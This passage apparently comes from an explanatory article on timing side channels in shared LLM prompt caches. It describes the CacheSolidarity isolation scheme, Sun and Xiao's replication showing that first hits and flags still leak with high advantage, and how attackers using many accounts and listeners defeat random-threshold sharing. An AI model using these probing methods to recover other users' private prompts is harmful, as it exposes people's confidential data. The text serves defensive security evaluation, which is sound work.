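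Even a perfect detector wouldn't solve the problem, because public text can reveal something private about the person who used it, as the retrieved Wikipedia passages did in the earlier test.

*CacheSolidarity* describes a system that tracks who uses cached text, regardless of its content. It records which user created each cache entry. The first time another user reuses some of that text, the system allows the hit and flags the last entry the two requests share. Later requests from other users can reuse the text up to the flag, but beyond it they can reuse only entries they created themselves. If a prober's first guess at a patient's name is wrong, the system flags the end of the form's fixed text, and all later guesses miss, even from different accounts. The paper reports up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than with separate caches.

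The system doesn't protect a secret at the very beginning of a prompt, or one that the attacker guesses correctly the first time. The second exception again exposes a document that the attacker already knows. Sun and Xiao ran the published code, after fixing a fault in how it cleared flags, and detected the first hit with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags also leaked information, because a victim's request can leave a flag that changes how much of a later probe hits the cache. An attacker could detect this with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

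To reduce its cost, the system is designed to switch off isolation when hits and misses take similar times, as they often do on a busy server. But listeners can reveal a hit even when the probe's own timing doesn't, as in Sun and Xiao's replay of Azure traffic, so such a switch could turn off the protection while an attack still works. (The published code doesn't include the switch, so Sun and Xiao left the isolation on throughout their tests.)

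A service can also wait to share a text until a secret random number of accounts have sent it, an idea first proposed for cloud storage. A single probe then reveals little, because the attacker doesn't know how many more copies are needed. However, Sun and Xiao note that an attacker with enough accounts can send all the copies needed to make the text shareable. If the attacker also knows when the victim will send a request, they can use listeners to tell whether that request hits the shared text.
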